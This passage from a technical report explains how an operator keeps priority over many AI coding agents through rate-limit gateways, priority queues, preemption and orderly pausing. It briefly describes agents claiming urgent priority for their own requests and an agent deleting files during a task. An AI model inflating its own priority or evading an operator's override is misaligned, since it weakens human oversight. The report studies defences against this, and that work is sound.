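These tests all counted surviving agents, and none measured how long an operator would wait. Keeping more agents alive also leaves more of them competing for tokens when the operator arrives. The nearest measurement comes from Kosorin and colleagues, whose gate cut the time within which 95% of high-priority requests finish from 3.5 seconds to 0.4. That figure seems to leave out time spent waiting at the gate, which was up to 1.9 seconds for 95% of requests across the test. Their simulated limits also reset every second, so waits under a real per-minute limit could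 be far longer.

### Planning requests in advance

A gateway reacts to requests as they arrive. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, 2026) instead describes a program that plans a whole job before it starts. The program takes a list of tasks, the dependencies between them, and the speed, price and limits of each available model, then chooses a model and a starting time for every task.

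To respect a rate limit, the program counts each request's tokens against the limit for 60 seconds after the request is sent, and never lets the total exceed the limit. If the limit is 160,000 tokens and three tasks need 80,000 each, two can start immediately and the third must wait a minute. If the estimates are right, a schedule that follows this rule also stays within a token bucket of the same size that starts full. The program replans the remaining work when a task fails, creates new tasks or takes much more or less time than expected.

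In simulations of 20 workflows, the planner finished in 123 seconds on average. A method that gave each ready task to whichever model would finish it soonest took 222 seconds and cost more. Planning once without revising was faster than both, at 98 seconds. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar traced much of the gap between the planner and planning once to revisions made after the budget had run short, which moved work to a free but slow local model. On 80 new workflows, a version of the planner that allowed slight overspending to save time closed about 72% of the gap.

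The planner still exceeded its budget in 38% of runs and hit an average of 1.3 rate-limit errors per run, because replies were longer than estimated and tasks created further tasks. The only run on real models was one job of eleven tasks. In the running example, any excess use would come out of the operator's reserve, so a gateway would still have to enforce the ceiling.

Planning works best when most of the tasks are known beforehand, as with a nightly batch of reports. The operator's share is then easy to protect, because the planner can schedule up to 160,000 tokens a minute and leave the other 40,000 unscheduled. A coding agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so much less can be planned in advance.

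## Putting the operator's requests first in the queue

When a gateway delays requests, they form a queue, and the gateway has to choose which one to send next. The operator's place in that queue matters whenever the reserve runs short, for instance when both reserved slots are busy and the operator has a third question.

### Four ways to order a queue

Suppose a server handles one call at a time, each call takes 30 seconds, and ten agent calls are waiting when the operator's request arrives.

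- **First-come order** serves requests as they arrived. The operator waits for the call in progress and then for the other ten, which takes over five minutes.
- **Strict priority** gives each request a priority class, a label that decides its place in the queue, and always serves the highest class that has a request waiting. The operator goes next and waits at most 30 seconds.
- **Weighted sharing** gives each group a share of the turns, such as one operator call for every four agent calls. If the operator sends three requests together, the second starts two and a half minutes after the first, and the third starts two and a half minutes after that.
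- **Ageing** raises a request's priority the longer it waits. If the operator's requests get a five-minute head start, each goes ahead of every agent request that has waited less than five minutes, but behind older ones.

Weighted sharing works well between groups of agents that all need steady progress, but less well for an operator, whose questions tend to come in bursts. Under strict priority, the third request would start one minute after the first.

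### How much priority shortens the wait

Queueing theory gives exact average waits for a simple case in which one server handles requests that arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process) and call lengths follow an exponential distribution. Most calls are then fairly short, and a few are several times the average.

Let *S* be the average call length. A group's load is the fraction of the server's time that its calls take up. Call the operator's load *ρₒ*, the agents' load *ρₐ* and their sum *ρ*, which has to be below 1. The average wait before a call starts is then

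- first-come order: *ρS* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) for everyone
- strict priority: *ρS* ÷ (1 − *ρₒ*) for the operator, and *ρS* ÷ [(1 − *ρₒ*)(1 − *ρ*)] for the agents
- strict priority, where the operator may also interrupt a running call: *ρₒS* ÷ (1 − *ρₒ*) for the operator

If calls average 30 seconds, the agents' load is 0.90 and the operator's is 0.02, the formulas give these waits:

| Order | Operator's average wait | Agents' average wait |
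|---|---|---|
| First-come | 345 seconds | 345 seconds |
| Strict priority | 28 seconds | 352 seconds |
| Strict priority with interruption | 0.6 seconds | 353 seconds |

The last figure for the agents includes the time that interrupted calls spend waiting to resume, and assumes that they lose no work.

Nearly all of the 28 seconds is spent waiting for the call in progress. The server is busy 92% of the time when an operator's request arrives. With exponential call lengths, a running call has another 30 seconds to go on average, however long it has already run, so the average wait for it is 92% of 30, or 27.6 seconds. Dividing by 0.98 to account for the occasional earlier request from the operator gives about 28. Priority therefore removes the wait behind other agents' requests, but the system has to interrupt the running call to remove the rest.

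Giving the operator priority delays the agents by only seven seconds, or 2%, because the operator sends so few requests. Some of the operator's requests wait longer than the average suggests. With priority, about 13% of them wait more than a minute, whereas in first-come order nearly 19% wait more than ten minutes.

#### What the model leaves out

Agents' calls may vary more than the model assumes. Virtamo's *Priority queues* gives a general formula that replaces *ρS* with *R*, the average time left on the running call, counted as zero when the server is idle. *R* depends on the square of the call length, so a few very long calls raise it a lot. If every call took exactly 30 seconds, the operator would wait 14 seconds on average. If nine in ten agent calls took 10 seconds and the tenth took 210, the agents' average would still be 30 seconds, but the operator's average wait would be about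 70. Capping the length of agents' replies can therefore shorten the operator's wait even if the agents produce as much text in total.

Most accounts can also run more than one call at once. The analysis is hard to extend to several slots, as Virtamo notes, unless call lengths in all classes follow an exponential distribution with the same average. In that case, with twenty slots at the same loads, the operator waits an average of about 12 seconds in first-come order and 1 second with priority. When all twenty slots are busy, one becomes free about every 1.5 seconds.

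The formulas also give rough estimates of waits under rate limits. At 200,000 tokens a minute, a request of 10,000 tokens uses three seconds of refill. If *S* is 3 seconds instead of 30, every wait in the table falls to a tenth of its length, and saved tokens in the bucket shorten the waits further.

Agents don't send requests at random either. An agent usually waits for one reply before sending its next request, so twenty agents normally have at most twenty calls waiting or running. But subagents and retries can push the load above 1, and then a first-come queue grows for as long as the overload lasts. Strict priority helps most when the agents are out of control like this, because the operator's average wait on the single server would still be only about 31 seconds.

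### Shepherd's priority scheduler

Shepherd Model Gateway (SMG) is open-source software that passes requests to a company's own model servers. Its developers first built it to spread requests better across copies of a model, as they write in PyTorch's *SMG*. Version 1.5.0 added a priority scheduler in June 2026, according to SMG's *Shepherd Model Gateway v1.5.0 Released*. The scheduler is off by default.

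SMG's *Priority Scheduling* describes four classes. The defaults in the table come from SMG's *Priority Scheduler Reference*.

| Class | Intended for | Reserved slots | Longest wait | Promotion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| system | Internal control programs | 32 | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| interactive | People waiting for a reply | 128, or 25% of all slots if that is more | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
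| default | Requests without a label | 10% of all slots | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| bulk | Background work | None | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |

A request goes through the scheduler as follows:

1. The caller names a class in the request. Shepherd treats a missing or misspelled name as default.
2. Shepherd looks up the highest class this caller may use and lowers the request to that class if it claims a higher one. It never raises a request.
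3. If a slot is free and no higher class has reserved it, the request starts and keeps the slot until its reply is complete.
4. Otherwise the request joins the queue for its class, where Shepherd keeps first-come order. A request from the system or interactive class may instead cancel a lower-class call that hasn't begun its reply.
5. When a slot becomes free, Shepherd serves the highest class that has a request waiting.

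Suppose a company has twenty slots and reserves two for the interactive class. It puts the operator in that class and the agents in the bulk class. The agents can fill the other eighteen slots. The operator's first two requests start immediately, and a third goes ahead of every waiting agent request except those Shepherd has promoted.

Each class has its own limit on queue length, so the agents can't fill the operator's queue. But Shepherd rejects an interactive request that has waited 30 seconds, and the operator's tool should then retry automatically. Shepherd also doesn't detect when a queued caller disconnects, so an operator who keeps canceling and resending a question may have to wait behind several abandoned copies of it.

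#### Promotion can lend out the reserve

Under strict priority, low-priority work can starve, meaning it waits indefinitely because higher-priority work keeps arriving. To prevent this, Shepherd promotes the first request in a class's queue once it has waited longer than the time in the last column of the table. A promoted request goes next and may use a slot that a higher class has reserved but isn't using. This tradeoff is deliberate in SMG's design.

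Promoting old requests can take the reserved slots away from the operator when the agents are busiest. Suppose each of the twenty agents starts five subagents, and all 120 send 30-second calls without a pause. Eighteen slots complete 36 calls a minute, so each of the 102 waiting requests waits nearly three minutes. Every agent request is then more than two minutes old when it reaches the front, and Shepherd promotes it into whichever slot is free, including the operator's two. Even if the agents used all twenty slots, their requests would wait two and a half minutes, so Shepherd would keep promoting them.

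Shepherd also checks for overdue requests, starting with the lowest class, before it follows the normal order. If it works as documented, the agents' overdue requests go ahead of the operator's new ones. The operator's main recourse would be to cancel a call that hasn't begun its reply.

An administrator can avoid this by setting bulk's promotion time above its five-minute waiting limit. Shepherd then refuses overdue agent requests instead of promoting them, and the agents have to try again.

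#### A configuration mistake removes the reserve

If Shepherd can't read its configuration file, or the reserved slots add up to more than the servers have, it logs an error, starts without the scheduler, and admits requests through an older limiter that has no classes or reserved slots. The servers keep working, so the operator may not find out until an emergency.

The scheduler's default settings reserve more slots than a small system has. The system and interactive classes together reserve at least 160 slots, and the default class reserves another tenth of the total, so the reserves fit only if there are at least 178 slots. A company with twenty slots that turned on the scheduler with its default settings would get no priority.

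A misspelled class name in the configuration file has the same effect, although Shepherd tolerates one in a request. Shepherd makes this choice only at startup, so if it restarts while half the model servers are down, the reserves may not fit, and the scheduler could stay off even after the servers recover. If servers fail while Shepherd is running, it shrinks the reserves instead. The reference describes this inconsistently, in one place as cutting the lowest classes first and in another as cutting all classes in proportion, so an operator who depends on exact reserve sizes should check which is correct.

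### Priority only matters where requests wait

A model server usually has its own queue. If a gateway forwards agents' requests as soon as they arrive, the requests wait in that queue, where the gateway can no longer reorder them. An operator's request can then wait behind all of them, even if it had the highest priority at the gateway.

llm-d, an open-source system for running models on a shared pool of servers, tries to keep the waiting in one place. According to llm-d's *Flow Control*, it holds requests at the gateway and lets only a small number queue at each server, enough to keep the server busy. When there is room, it chooses the next request in three steps:

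1. It takes the highest priority level that has a request waiting.
2. Within that level it chooses a caller, for example by giving each one a turn.
3. It takes one of that caller's requests, by default the oldest.

The second step helps when several people supervise agents. If one of them runs a script that sends 200 questions about logs at high priority, a colleague with a single question waits for one of those questions to be processed instead of all 200.

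llm-d doesn't reserve capacity unless an administrator configures it to. When the pool is full, it stops sending requests at every priority level, as Red Hat's *Managing mixed workloads with priority queuing* explains, and the operator has to wait for something to finish. An administrator can instead set a lower ceiling for the agents' level. If the agents' requests stop at 80% of the pool's capacity, the operator's can use the rest. The default way of measuring how full the pool is lags behind events, so a sudden burst from the agents may pass the ceiling before llm-d reacts.

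In August 2026 Red Hat made this queue generally available in a product it sells and published a test on gpt-oss-20b. In the top three of four priority classes, replies mostly began within a second, while batch work waited much longer. Red Hat found that a lower ceiling protects urgent requests better but makes other requests start waiting sooner. It advises customers to test the settings on their own models and traffic.

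Like Shepherd, llm-d may stop protecting the operator's requests during a fault. If the queueing program crashes, the recommended setup sends all requests straight to the model servers without any priority. The alternative setting rejects all requests, including the operator's.

#### NVIDIA Dynamo

NVIDIA's Dynamo, another system for serving models, lets callers attach a priority to each request. According to NVIDIA's *Priority Scheduling*, however, priority does not reserve capacity, and its strict form does not preempt work that Dynamo has already admitted. It affects the router, which assigns requests to servers, only when requests are waiting there. A new agent request can even be admitted directly while the operator's request is still in the queue.

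Dynamo offers two kinds of priority label, strict and ordinary. Strict priority always puts a higher number ahead of a lower one within one router's queue, but it doesn't carry over to the model server. Ordinary priority does carry over if the server supports it and an administrator has turned it on. With the default settings, the router treats a request with ordinary priority as if it had arrived earlier. This builds in ageing, because an agent's request that has waited long enough still goes ahead of the operator's.

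The router treats negative priorities as zero, so an administrator can't set agents' requests below normal priority and has to raise the priority of the operator's requests instead. A company with several routers also has several queues, so an operator's request at the front of one queue may wait while agents' requests go through another.

### When the provider's limit is already used up

Shepherd, llm-d and Dynamo order requests for servers the company runs itself. A gateway in front of a commercial provider controls the order of requests only until it sends them. The provider then checks each request against the account's limits and ignores the priority the gateway gave it. If the token bucket is empty, the provider refuses the operator's request just as it would an agent's.

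Under a rate limit, the gateway can still help by holding back the agents' requests until the bucket has enough tokens for the operator's request. It has to do so even when the bucket already has enough for an agent's request. Otherwise the agents' smaller requests keep draining the bucket, as they did with the log summary in the running example, and the operator waits indefinitely at the front of the queue. Holding the agents back leaves some tokens unused for a few seconds.

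This fails if any agents bypass the gateway, and it can't help once a monthly cap is spent.

### Paid priority from providers

Some providers sell priority, but it mostly moves a customer's requests ahead of other customers', while the operator is competing with agents on the same account.

OpenAI called its version priority processing until 30 July 2026 and now calls it Fast mode. It makes replies up to 2.5 times as fast, but it shares one rate limit with standard requests to the same model, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*. If the agents have used up that limit, the operator's requests won't get through even in Fast mode. Anthropic's product of the same name has separate rate limits. OpenAI's Fast mode also costs twice the standard price for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that price, the running example's $150 reserve would cover six rounds of review and repair instead of thirteen.

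OpenAI may also move Fast mode requests back to standard speed if a customer's traffic grows too quickly. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* describes this as rare and says that traffic from all of a customer's projects counts towards that growth. A surge from the agents could therefore slow the operator's requests even if the operator works in a separate project. Microsoft likewise downgrades priority requests on its Azure cloud when traffic rises quickly or when demand for priority processing peaks.

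Anthropic no longer sells its Priority Tier, and customers who still have a commitment can't use it with newer models such as Opus 5.5. The commitment covers a set number of input and output tokens a minute on one model version. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, requests use this capacity by default when it is available, so agents on the account will use it before the operator needs it unless their requests set the service tier to `standard_only`. A gateway can add that setting to every agent request.

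Amazon Bedrock sells both priority and reserved capacity. Priority requests share a quota with ordinary ones, while reserved capacity is separate, according to AWS's *Service tiers for optimizing performance and cost*. Customers buy the reserved tier as a fixed number of tokens a minute for one or three months, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) explains. Use beyond the reserved amount overflows to the standard tier. An operator who reserves 40,000 tokens a minute and sends more than that may therefore be drawing on the quota that the agents have exhausted.

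Of these products, only separately reserved capacity protects the operator from the agents, and only if the agents' requests can't use it.

### When the agents' work never gets its turn

The operator's requests make up a load of only 0.02, so they can hardly starve the agents, but starvation becomes a risk when more of the traffic has high priority. If half of a total load of 0.92 had high priority, the formulas would give an average wait of 51 seconds for high-priority requests and 639 seconds for low-priority ones, which is nearly twice as long as low-priority requests would wait in first-come order.

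*PROSERVE* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested a workload of this kind, with half of the requests randomly labeled high priority and their timely output counted as worth twice as much. Strict priority starved the low-priority requests and lowered the total value. Dividing the servers between the two classes in fixed shares also did badly, because one class's servers sat idle while the other's were overloaded.

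The ProServe scheduler estimates how long each request will take. While it can meet every deadline, it serves the request with the nearest deadline first. As the load rises, it favors the urgent requests that give the most value for each second of work. It beat the other methods by up to 35% in total value and met up to 52% more of its response-time targets.

These results aren't a reason to avoid strict priority for an operator, whose requests are a small part of the traffic. Counting an operator's request as worth only two of an agent's also makes little sense when the operator is trying to stop the agents from doing damage. The results matter more for a company that gives high priority to all its staff or to every scheduled report. An operator's routine log summaries can share a class with the agents' work, which leaves the high-priority class for overrides.

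#### Promoting old requests without losing the benefit

Ageing, which promotes requests that have waited too long, is the usual remedy for starvation, but too much of it brings back the original problem. Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving*, using a simulation based on 100 periods of real traffic from Microsoft's cloud. Their scheduler put requests with short replies ahead of those with long ones, and they compared several ways of ageing the long ones.

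The last two columns show the wait that 99% of requests stayed under.

| Order | Average wait | Short requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-come | 0.179 seconds | 0.771 seconds | 0.766 seconds |
| Short first, no promotion | 0.123 seconds | 0.285 seconds | 2.097 seconds |
| Short first, every overdue long request promoted | 0.178 seconds | 0.970 seconds | 0.491 seconds |
| Short first, with a quota on promotions | 0.146 seconds | 0.565 seconds | 1.446 seconds |

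When the scheduler promoted every overdue request, the average wait was almost the same as in first-come order, and the slowest short requests waited longer than they would have without priority. The quota allowed one promotion after every five short requests, which kept over half of the improvement in average wait.

The operator's requests correspond to the short requests here, except that they get priority because of who sent them and may be long. Waits in the simulation are far shorter than those of coding agents, so only the pattern carries over. A gateway could use the same quota, serving one overdue agent request after every five from the operator. A long review would then slow the agents without stopping them entirely, and the operator would never wait behind a whole backlog of promoted agent requests.

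The gateway should also keep promoted requests out of the operator's reserved slots. If an account has twenty slots and two are reserved, the other eighteen are enough to keep the agents' queue moving. The agents can take turns or use ageing among themselves without affecting the operator.

### When every agent claims to be urgent

If agents choose their own priority class, each has a reason to choose the highest. The table shows how the average wait on the same single server changes as agents label more of their requests urgent, which puts those requests in the operator's class.

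| Agent requests labeled urgent | Operator and urgent requests | Other agent requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 seconds | 352 seconds |
| 10% | 31 seconds | 388 seconds |
| 50% | 52 seconds | 651 seconds |
| 90% | 162 seconds | 34 minutes |
| All | 345 seconds | – |

At first the operator hardly notices, because 10% adds only three seconds. But agents that keep the ordinary label wait longer and longer, which gives them more reason to change it. Once they have all changed it, the queue is back to first-come order. An agent may do this without any intent to deceive, because it has instructions to finish quickly or because a developer copied the urgent setting from another project.

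The gateway can fix this by assigning the class from the caller's key, or at least by setting a maximum for each key. According to llm-d, companies should remove any priority label that comes from outside and have a trusted gateway add the right one. Shepherd sets a ceiling for each caller, so an agent with a ceiling of bulk stays in bulk whatever class it claims. Shepherd also counts each attempt to claim a higher class, so the administrator can see which agents do this.

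Shepherd sets one priority ceiling for each caller, so the operator and the agents need to be separate callers in its records. A caller that isn't on Shepherd's list can go no higher than the default class, so an unlisted operator gets no priority even with the right label. The sample command in SMG's reference raises that ceiling to interactive for every unlisted caller. An administrator who copies the command without listing the agents lets all of them into the operator's class.

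Some agent work is more urgent than the rest, such as restoring a service that customers are using. The company can give this work a priority class above ordinary agent work but below the operator's requests, and limit how many requests may use that class each hour. Agents can then compete for the class without delaying an override.

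## Interrupting agent work to free capacity

Priority puts the operator's request first in the queue, but the request still has to wait while agents' calls occupy every slot. Preemption ends some of those calls early. In the single-server example, it cut the operator's average wait from 28 seconds to under one second, assuming that interrupted calls lose no work. In practice, an interrupted agent can lose anywhere from none to all of the work it has done since it started.

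### What each interruption frees

| Work interrupted | Capacity freed | Work lost | When the capacity returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request still in the queue | A place in the queue | None | Immediately |
| An admitted request with no output yet | One slot | The model's reading of the input | Almost immediately |
| A response in progress | One slot, plus memory on the company's own servers | The partial reply, or only time if the server can resume it | After the model's current step |
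| A tool call | Processor time on the agent's machine | Whatever the tool had half done | When the tool has stopped |
| A whole task | Everything the task would have used from then on | The session, unless someone saved it | Seconds after a kill, or minutes after an orderly pause |

The timing in the third row comes from a reply in the forum thread *How is vLLM handling internal queue requests?* According to the reply, vLLM, a widely used program for running models, drops canceled requests from the queue before they run but may finish the current step of a request that is already running.

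In the running example, canceling a request on the commercial account frees its slot but doesn't return its tokens to the bucket. The bucket's refill helps the operator only if the agents send no new requests. The company should also test whether its provider frees a slot as soon as the gateway disconnects, because the model might keep generating a reply that nobody will receive.

### Which calls Shepherd cancels

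Shepherd, the gateway with four priority classes, interrupts only calls that haven't begun their reply. According to SMG, it does so when a request from the system or interactive class arrives and finds no slot it can use:

1. Shepherd looks for running calls from lower classes that have not yet sent the first byte of a reply.
2. Among these it chooses the lowest class and, within that class, the call it admitted most recently, because the servers have done the least work on it.
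3. It cancels that call and gives the slot to the new request. If the call sends its first byte before Shepherd has selected it, the call survives.
4. If the slot isn't free within a short time, the new request joins its queue and waits for it there.

Each new request can cancel at most one call, so an operator who sends five requests can displace up to five.

The rule prevents replies from being cut off while people are reading them. Nobody reads most agents' replies as they appear, so the rule is less useful for agents' calls, and it can leave the operator waiting for long ones to finish. Suppose the operator's two reserved slots are busy and agents' calls fill the other eighteen. Each call produces no output for its first three seconds, and Shepherd can cancel it only then. If calls last 30 seconds and start at scattered times, that is a tenth of each call, so the chance that Shepherd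 finds none to cancel is 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. If calls last five minutes, the chance is 0.99¹⁸, or 83%.

In the second case, one of the agents' calls ends about every 17 seconds, so the wait is usually tolerable. If the calls all started together, the wait can reach nearly five minutes, and the operator's tool would have to send the request about ten times because of Shepherd's 30-second queue limit.

A company could avoid this by having its agents request each reply in one piece instead of as a stream. The first byte should then arrive only when the reply is complete, so Shepherd could cancel the call at any time before that. Each cancellation would waste more work, though choosing the newest call to cancel limits the loss.

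### How a serving engine interrupts a response

A company that runs its own models can interrupt a reply partway through and continue it later. The serving engine, the program that runs a model on graphics processors (GPUs), stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation to write the next one. These stored results are called the attention state or KV cache. In *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a cache size of 2.44 GiB for a 10,000-token conversation with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Twenty agents with conversations of that length would need nearly 49 GiB.

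When GPU memory runs short, the engine removes one response's state to make room for others. It has two ways to bring the response back:

- **Recomputation** discards the state and keeps only the text. The model later reads the text again to rebuild the state, which takes GPU time.
- **Offloading** copies the state to the computer's main memory and copies it back later. This saves the GPU time but needs a lot of main memory.

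vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* describes recomputation as the default in that engine, because it adds less overhead in the current design. Which method is faster depends on the machine. *Stream2LLM* (2026) describes a server that measures both costs on its own hardware beforehand and picks the cheaper one each time. A recomputation that takes 50 milliseconds on an H100, a powerful GPU, may take 200 on an A40. Those measurements come from idle machines, so they may be too low for a server that is busy enough to need preemption.

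#### Priority does not always trigger preemption

In vLLM, a high-priority request might not automatically interrupt a low-priority one. The April feature request *Priority scheduling supports preemption of requests in the running queue* (2026) points out that the engine evicts low-priority responses only when resources such as memory run short. If the engine has reached its maximum number of running requests but still has memory to spare, even the most urgent request waits.

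SGLang, another serving engine, can interrupt running work for an incoming request if an administrator has turned on priority scheduling. According to its *Server Arguments*, the incoming request's priority must exceed the running request's by a threshold (10 by default). With that default, if the agents have priority 0 and the operator has priority 5, the operator's requests go to the front of the queue but don't interrupt the agents' running requests.

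The engine can also interrupt the operator's own response. Adnan, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) note in *Cascade* that when memory runs out, vLLM's ordinary first-come scheduling evicts the most recently admitted request. If an operator steps in while the agents are busy, that request is probably the operator's. A company that runs vLLM should therefore turn on priority scheduling, which won't free a slot but will make the engine evict the agents' responses instead.

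#### How long interrupted responses wait

Shi and colleagues measured how preemption affects long responses by replaying 399 olympiad-level mathematics problems on eight GPUs. They compared their own system, Stint, with a version of vLLM that discards a preempted response's state and recomputes it later. Stint offloads the state instead, gives priority to the responses that have been waiting longest, and protects each returning response from preemption until it has written 64 new tokens.

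| | Discard and recompute | Stint |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptions per run | 510 | 1,376 |
| Responses that paused for over a minute | 23% | 0% |
| Responses that paused for over five minutes | 16% | 0% |
| Longest pause | 13.5 minutes | 49 seconds |
| Median response's longest pause | 0.24 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Peak main memory | 328 GiB | 1,357 GiB |

Stint interrupted responses more often but finished the whole set sooner, with 12% more output per second. It gave no such benefit on workloads with short outputs.

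Most of the delay came from waiting for GPU memory. In a smaller test, that wait made up at least 98% of the time between an interruption and the next token. Shi and colleagues moved data at about 50 gigabytes a second, so copying the state of a 10,000-token conversation would take only about a twentieth of a second each way. A brief interruption can therefore pause an agent's response for many minutes if other agents take the memory as soon as it becomes free. An operator who preempts a few agents should hold the others back until the preempted ones have resumed.

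Reloading takes longer when the connection to the GPU is slow or the state is on disk. In Adnan and colleagues' simulations, which used bandwidth measured on real machines, 42% of requests that reused state from main memory over a standard link had to wait for it to load. Half of those waited more than 0.4 seconds, and one in a hundred waited more than 4.6 seconds. A faster link cut these waits to about a thirteenth of their length.

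#### Limits on preemption, and why an operator needs an exemption

Preempting too freely wastes more work than it saves. Cascade, a scheduler by Adnan and colleagues, lets a request that is blocked for lack of memory interrupt others only if doing so would let it meet a deadline it would otherwise miss. It does not interrupt responses that are nearly finished, have just resumed or have already been interrupted twice. Even with these rules, preemption restarted 18% to 20% of requests on two large models, and the servers often recomputed more tokens than the interruption had gained.

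Adnan and colleagues therefore added two limits. The scheduler allows fewer than 20 preemptions in any ten seconds, and an incoming request can interrupt other work only if its input and expected output together are at least as large as all the work it would displace.

The size rule makes sense for total output, but it can block an operator's short requests. A 1,000-token question with an expected answer of 500 tokens could not displace an agent that has processed 10,000 tokens, whereas a 100,000-token log review could, even though the question might be more urgent. A company that adopts such limits should exempt the operator's requests from them.

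### Tool calls in progress

While an agent waits for a tool to finish, it usually has no model call open. Killing the tool in that case frees no slots or tokens, and it can leave a file half written or a database half updated.

On a company's own servers, the waiting agent may still hold memory. *Barter* (2026) describes the tradeoff. If the engine keeps the agent's attention state during the tool call, the agent can continue as soon as the tool returns, but another request may have to wait for memory. If the engine reclaims the memory, the other request can start, but the agent may have to rebuild its state later. The operator can therefore free this memory without killing the tool. The usual reason to kill a tool is to stop what it is doing rather than to free model capacity.

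### Pausing a whole task

Stopping individual calls frees capacity only briefly, because the agent's program soon sends more. For a long review, the operator has to stop the agent's tasks.

Killing agents is the expensive way to free capacity. In the incident that led to HiveMind, each failed agent had used about 45,000 tokens. If the operator killed all twenty agents in the running example at that point and restarted them from scratch, they would need 900,000 tokens to get back to where they were, which is 4.5 minutes of the account's full rate limit and about $3. The loss grows with the length of the tasks. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that one coding session may use up to 500,000 tokens, so killing twenty of those sessions could lose 10 million tokens, or 50 minutes and $33.

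Saving the agents' state first avoids most of this. If each agent then continues with its usual request of 10,000 tokens, all twenty can resume for 200,000 tokens, which they would have sent anyway. An orderly pause takes six steps:

1. **Block new calls.** The gateway refuses or holds every model call from the agents, their subagents and their scheduled jobs. The operator's key keeps working.
2. **Deal with irreversible steps.** If an agent is in the middle of a payment or a database change, let the step finish, or undo it if there is a tested way to do so. Stop the other tools.
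3. **Save the state.** Store each agent's conversation, its files and a record of what it has done outside its own machine.
4. **Release the slots.** Cancel the remaining model calls and free the workers that ran the jobs.
5. **Hold back retries.** Keep the agents' programs from sending the canceled calls again until the operator releases them.
6. **Resume in order.** Start the most important tasks first and leave a gap between them. At one agent every four seconds, fifteen agents send 150,000 tokens in the first minute, which is within their ceiling of 160,000.

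This order applies to agents that are working normally. If an agent is deleting files, the second step could let the damage continue, so the operator should kill the agent and its commands first and recover the lost work afterward.

The operator may not need to pause every agent. Pausing ten frees 100,000 tokens a minute, and choosing the ten that started most recently puts the least work at risk.

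Schedulers for large computing jobs have similar procedures, with safeguards. CIQ's *priority and preemption* describes one that is off by default and evicts only jobs marked as preemptible. A job must also have run for a minimum time before it can be evicted, which keeps the scheduler from repeatedly starting and stopping it. A company that relies on such a scheduler for override has to mark the agents' jobs in advance. It also needs a separate emergency stop, because the scheduler can't evict an agent that goes wrong before the minimum time has passed.

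#### What to save

A saved conversation is not enough to resume an interrupted agent if its files or databases changed while it was paused. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, stores the state of the environment, the history visible to the agent, the task, the tool settings and a procedure for restoring them all. Before the model acts again, the benchmark checks the restored environment against recorded tool outputs, database values and file fingerprints. An operator could use the same checks to detect whether a colleague edited a file during the pause.

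The agent's own resume feature may be unreliable. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on long research tasks, reports that the resume function in Anthropic's toolkit didn't work dependably, so the researchers fed the old transcript into a new session, cutting it to 140,000 characters where necessary. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool sometimes started a new conversation without reporting an error. Both tools may have improved since February, but a company should test pausing and resuming before relying on it. Shortening a transcript, like compacting it, may also remove the operator's standing restrictions.

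For its own agent, ResearchGym saves the transcript after every turn. If the agent stopped during a tool call, ResearchGym removes the unanswered request from the transcript so that it doesn't confuse the model. It also carries over the estimated cost of unfinished calls. Otherwise, an agent could get part of its budget back each time someone paused it.

Removing the unfinished request is also risky. If the tool had already sent an email when the agent stopped, the restored conversation will have no record of it, so the agent may send it again.

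#### Actions that happen twice

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank. An agent running on Qwen3-32B transferred money, and the researchers then restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The agent repeated the transfer in all ten trials with a restoration and in none of the ten without one.

Banks and other services normally catch duplicate requests by their reference numbers. This works for an ordinary program, which sends the same number when it repeats a request. The restored agent wrote a new request with a new number, so the bank treated it as a second payment. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call will happen only once.

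How much work an interrupted agent repeats depends on where its framework puts checkpoints. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) compares two popular frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. LangGraph divides work into steps and, on resuming, reruns every model and tool call after the last saved step. CrewAI by default saves only when a task is complete, so an agent stopped near the end of a long task may repeat nearly all of it.

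Resuming an agent twice can also repeat an action. In *Resume Means Resume* (2026), the researchers paused a LangGraph agent before a tool call and approved the call, and the tool ran once. When they resumed the agent again with a changed decision, LangGraph ignored the change and ran the tool a second time with the old value. In another LangGraph setup, a stray second resume did nothing, and an agent built with OpenAI's toolkit did not repeat its charge after it was restored, so each setup needs its own test.

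Zheng and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible call. If a restored agent makes an equivalent call, the program returns the recorded result without running the tool. If the agent tries something different, such as paying another person, the program blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. They have not built the program. Their design also uses a model to compare the calls, and running that model would need capacity during an emergency. A simpler version could hold every irreversible call after a restoration until the operator has compared it with the recorded calls.

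### When interrupted agents retry at once

Most agent programs automatically retry failed calls, which can undo the benefit of preemption within seconds. When Shepherd cancels a call, it returns an instruction to retry after one second, according to SMG. A gateway in front of a commercial provider might do the same.

Suppose the bucket is empty when the operator needs to send a 20,000-token log, and such a gateway cancels the calls of all twenty agents in the running example to make room. A second later, all twenty agents retry. Their smaller requests keep draining the bucket before it holds enough for the log, just as they did before the cancellation. After a minute, all twenty agents are running again, but their partly finished replies are lost and the log still hasn't gone through.

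The usual remedy is to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay so that callers don't all return together. HiveMind's formula for the delay before retry *k* is

*dₖ* = min(*d*ₘₐₓ, *d* × 2ᵏ + a random amount between 0 and *d*)

where *d* is the basic delay and *d*ₘₐₓ the longest allowed. With a basic delay of one second, *k* = 3 gives a wait of between eight and nine seconds. The random part doesn't grow, so if all twenty agents failed together, their retries arrive within one second of each other and ask for 200,000 tokens. The bucket needs a full minute to supply that many. And if the error includes a waiting time, HiveMind uses that instead, which removes the random part altogether.

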